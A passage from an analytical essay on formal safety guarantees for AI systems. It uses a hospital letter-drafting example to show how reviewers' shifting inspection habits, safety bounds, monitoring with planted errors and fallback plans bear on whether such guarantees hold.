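If engineers know how people will respond, they can include the response in the world model and verify the system at the point where behavior settles. Suppose the hospital's reviewers inspect 30 percent of drafts when no harm occurs, and 25 percentage points more for each 1 percent of letters that cause harm. With harm, h, in percent,

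share inspected = 0.30 + 0.25h

h = 2 × (1 − share inspected)

Both equations hold when h is 0.93 and reviewers inspect 53 percent. At that point nobody has a reason to change their behavior, as at a stable point in performative prediction. The system therefore fails the 0.5 percent limit, and the engineers would have to cut its error rate from 2 to 0.87 percent to meet it.

To do this calculation, they need the figure of 0.25 before the reviewers have worked with the system. They could take it from a similar hospital, or derive it from a structural model of the reviewers' beliefs about the system and what reviewers gain by inspecting. Either source may be wrong, and DSGE-Gym's networks learned to predict behavior under new rules only from models that had already computed that behavior. Lucas's condition that people understand the rule also applies, and reviewers can hardly understand a system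 that its developer changes every few weeks.

Behavior may also fail to settle. If reviewers add 100 percentage points of inspection for each 1 percent of harm, both equations hold at harm of 0.47 percent, which is within the limit. But suppose reviewers base each month's inspections on the previous month's harm. After a month without harm, they inspect 30 percent, and harm rises to 1.4 percent. The next month they inspect everything, harm falls to zero, and the cycle repeats. Harm averages 0.7 percent, so a proof that considers only harm of 0.47 percent would be misleading. The engineers also have to verify how harm changes over time, which requires knowing how quickly people react.

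### Bounds instead of forecasts

Defenders of formal guarantees have a good reply to Lucas, which is that a guarantee does not require a forecast of what people will do. It needs only a set of possible behaviors, Θ, that is wide enough to include whatever they actually do. The engineers then prove that

H(λ, θ) ≤ b for every θ in Θ

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both easy to understand and highly accurate. They propose instead that the world model list a set of possible behaviors for each person and that the verifier check all of them.

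The hospital may be unable to predict whether reviewers will inspect 40 or 80 percent of drafts next year, but it can much more easily defend the claim that they will inspect at least 30 percent. The worst-case harm rate is then 1.4 percent, and to guarantee a rate of at most 0.5 percent, the engineers must reduce the error rate to 0.71 percent. If they don't trust the 30 percent minimum, they can assume that reviewers inspect nothing. The error rate then has to be 0.5 percent, because the guarantee doesn't count any errors the reviewers catch.

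For many systems, no useful safety guarantee can cover the full range of human behavior. Engineers cannot guarantee that a self-driving car will avoid every collision if other drivers may do anything, including ramming it on purpose. They therefore have to limit the guarantee to a range of plausible driving, and they judge what is plausible from today's roads. If drivers become bolder around self-driving cars, their behavior may fall outside that range. Guaranteeing safety over a range is still better than relying on a single forecast, because the guarantee holds even if behavior changes moderately.

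People may also change something that the engineers did not think to include. Suppose the hospital likes the system and starts using it for complicated cases, where 6 percent of drafts contain harmful errors. With 30 percent inspected, the rate of harm is 4.2 percent. The reviewers stayed within their limits, but the proof depended on the difficulty of the cases staying the same.

Critics can accept all the mathematics and still object that the world is too complex for anyone to write down such a set. Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers. The first is that a guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε in each period, a property proved for n periods holds in reality with a probability of at least

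(1 − ε)ⁿ

With a chance of 0.1 percent a day, this gives 69 percent after a year. But ε has to hold while the system is in use. If people are most likely to change their behavior after months of good results, an estimate from the first weeks will be too low.

Their second answer is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument applies to deliberate plans by a powerful system, but the hospital's system causes harm without any plan, because people stop checking it.

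The defenders also reply, correctly, that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. If the hospital had simply tested its system while reviewers were inspecting 90 percent of drafts, it would have made the same mistake without writing the assumption down. The critics still worry that an official who sees the word "guaranteed" may not read the list of assumptions, and may allow uses that a test report would not have justified.

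### Deployments too small to change habits

A hospital could also use the system on so few drafts that reviewers hardly adjust to it, much as Leeper and Zha's modest interventions don't change people's beliefs about policy. After 200 drafts, reviewers who inspect 90 percent of them will have seen about four errors. They could not reliably tell this system from one that makes twice as many mistakes, so they have little reason to change their habits. After 20,000 drafts, they will have seen about 360 errors and can judge the system quite accurately.

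The old figures are therefore a reasonable guide for a small trial, but the hospital gives up most of the benefit during the trial. The trial also can't show what will happen later. If reviewers relax only after thousands of good drafts, every small trial will succeed, and the hospital will expand the system just before the results stop applying. Expanding in stages helps if each stage lasts long enough for habits to change.

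Many small deployments can also add up to a large one. Each STOC author may submit at most five papers, but the total number of submissions still doubled. A hospital can limit its own use of AI, but its reviewers also pick up habits from the AI they use at home and in other jobs.

### Withdrawing a guarantee

A guarantee can instead come with a check on its assumptions. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold on the road. If they don't, a backup system takes over. The backup has to meet only a smaller set of core safety rules, and its proof relies on weaker assumptions. ARIA's program includes similar checks that compare incoming observations with the model of the environment.

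The hospital needs to know whether reviewers still inspect at least 75 percent of drafts. Counting the drafts they mark as inspected is easy but unreliable, since a tired reviewer can click "approved" without reading. Planting 100 known errors each month is a better test. Reviewers who inspect 90 percent of drafts will catch about 90 of the errors, and those who inspect 75 percent will catch about 75. An alarm that goes off when they catch fewer than 82 would rarely do so by mistake, and would miss a fall to 75 percent only about one month in fifteen. Planting errors creates extra work, and the hospital must make sure that none of them reaches a patient.

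Monitoring cannot prevent the harm that occurs before the alarm. If the hospital sends 10,000 letters a month and inspection drops to 30 percent at the start of a month, 140 letters with harmful errors go out that month instead of 20. Some harm before the alarm may be tolerable for letters, but not for a system that could cause a disaster within an hour of starting to fail.

Some researchers want systems to update their models as well as check them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a world model as they act, keep it in a form that a verifier can analyze, and correct departures from their specifications. In June 2026, the US standards agency NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security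 of AI systems. Updating keeps a model closer to current behavior, but the new data describe how people respond to the current system, so each change to the system can make the data outdated again.

The hospital also needs a safe fallback. If it switches the system off, staff have to write the letters themselves, and they may be out of practice or have left. In the Polish study, a fallback plan that relied on the doctors' original detection rate would have been too optimistic three months later. Engineers should therefore test the fallback after people have worked with the system for a while. The Norwegian trial was in effect such a test, and its doctors did about as well without AI as they had before.
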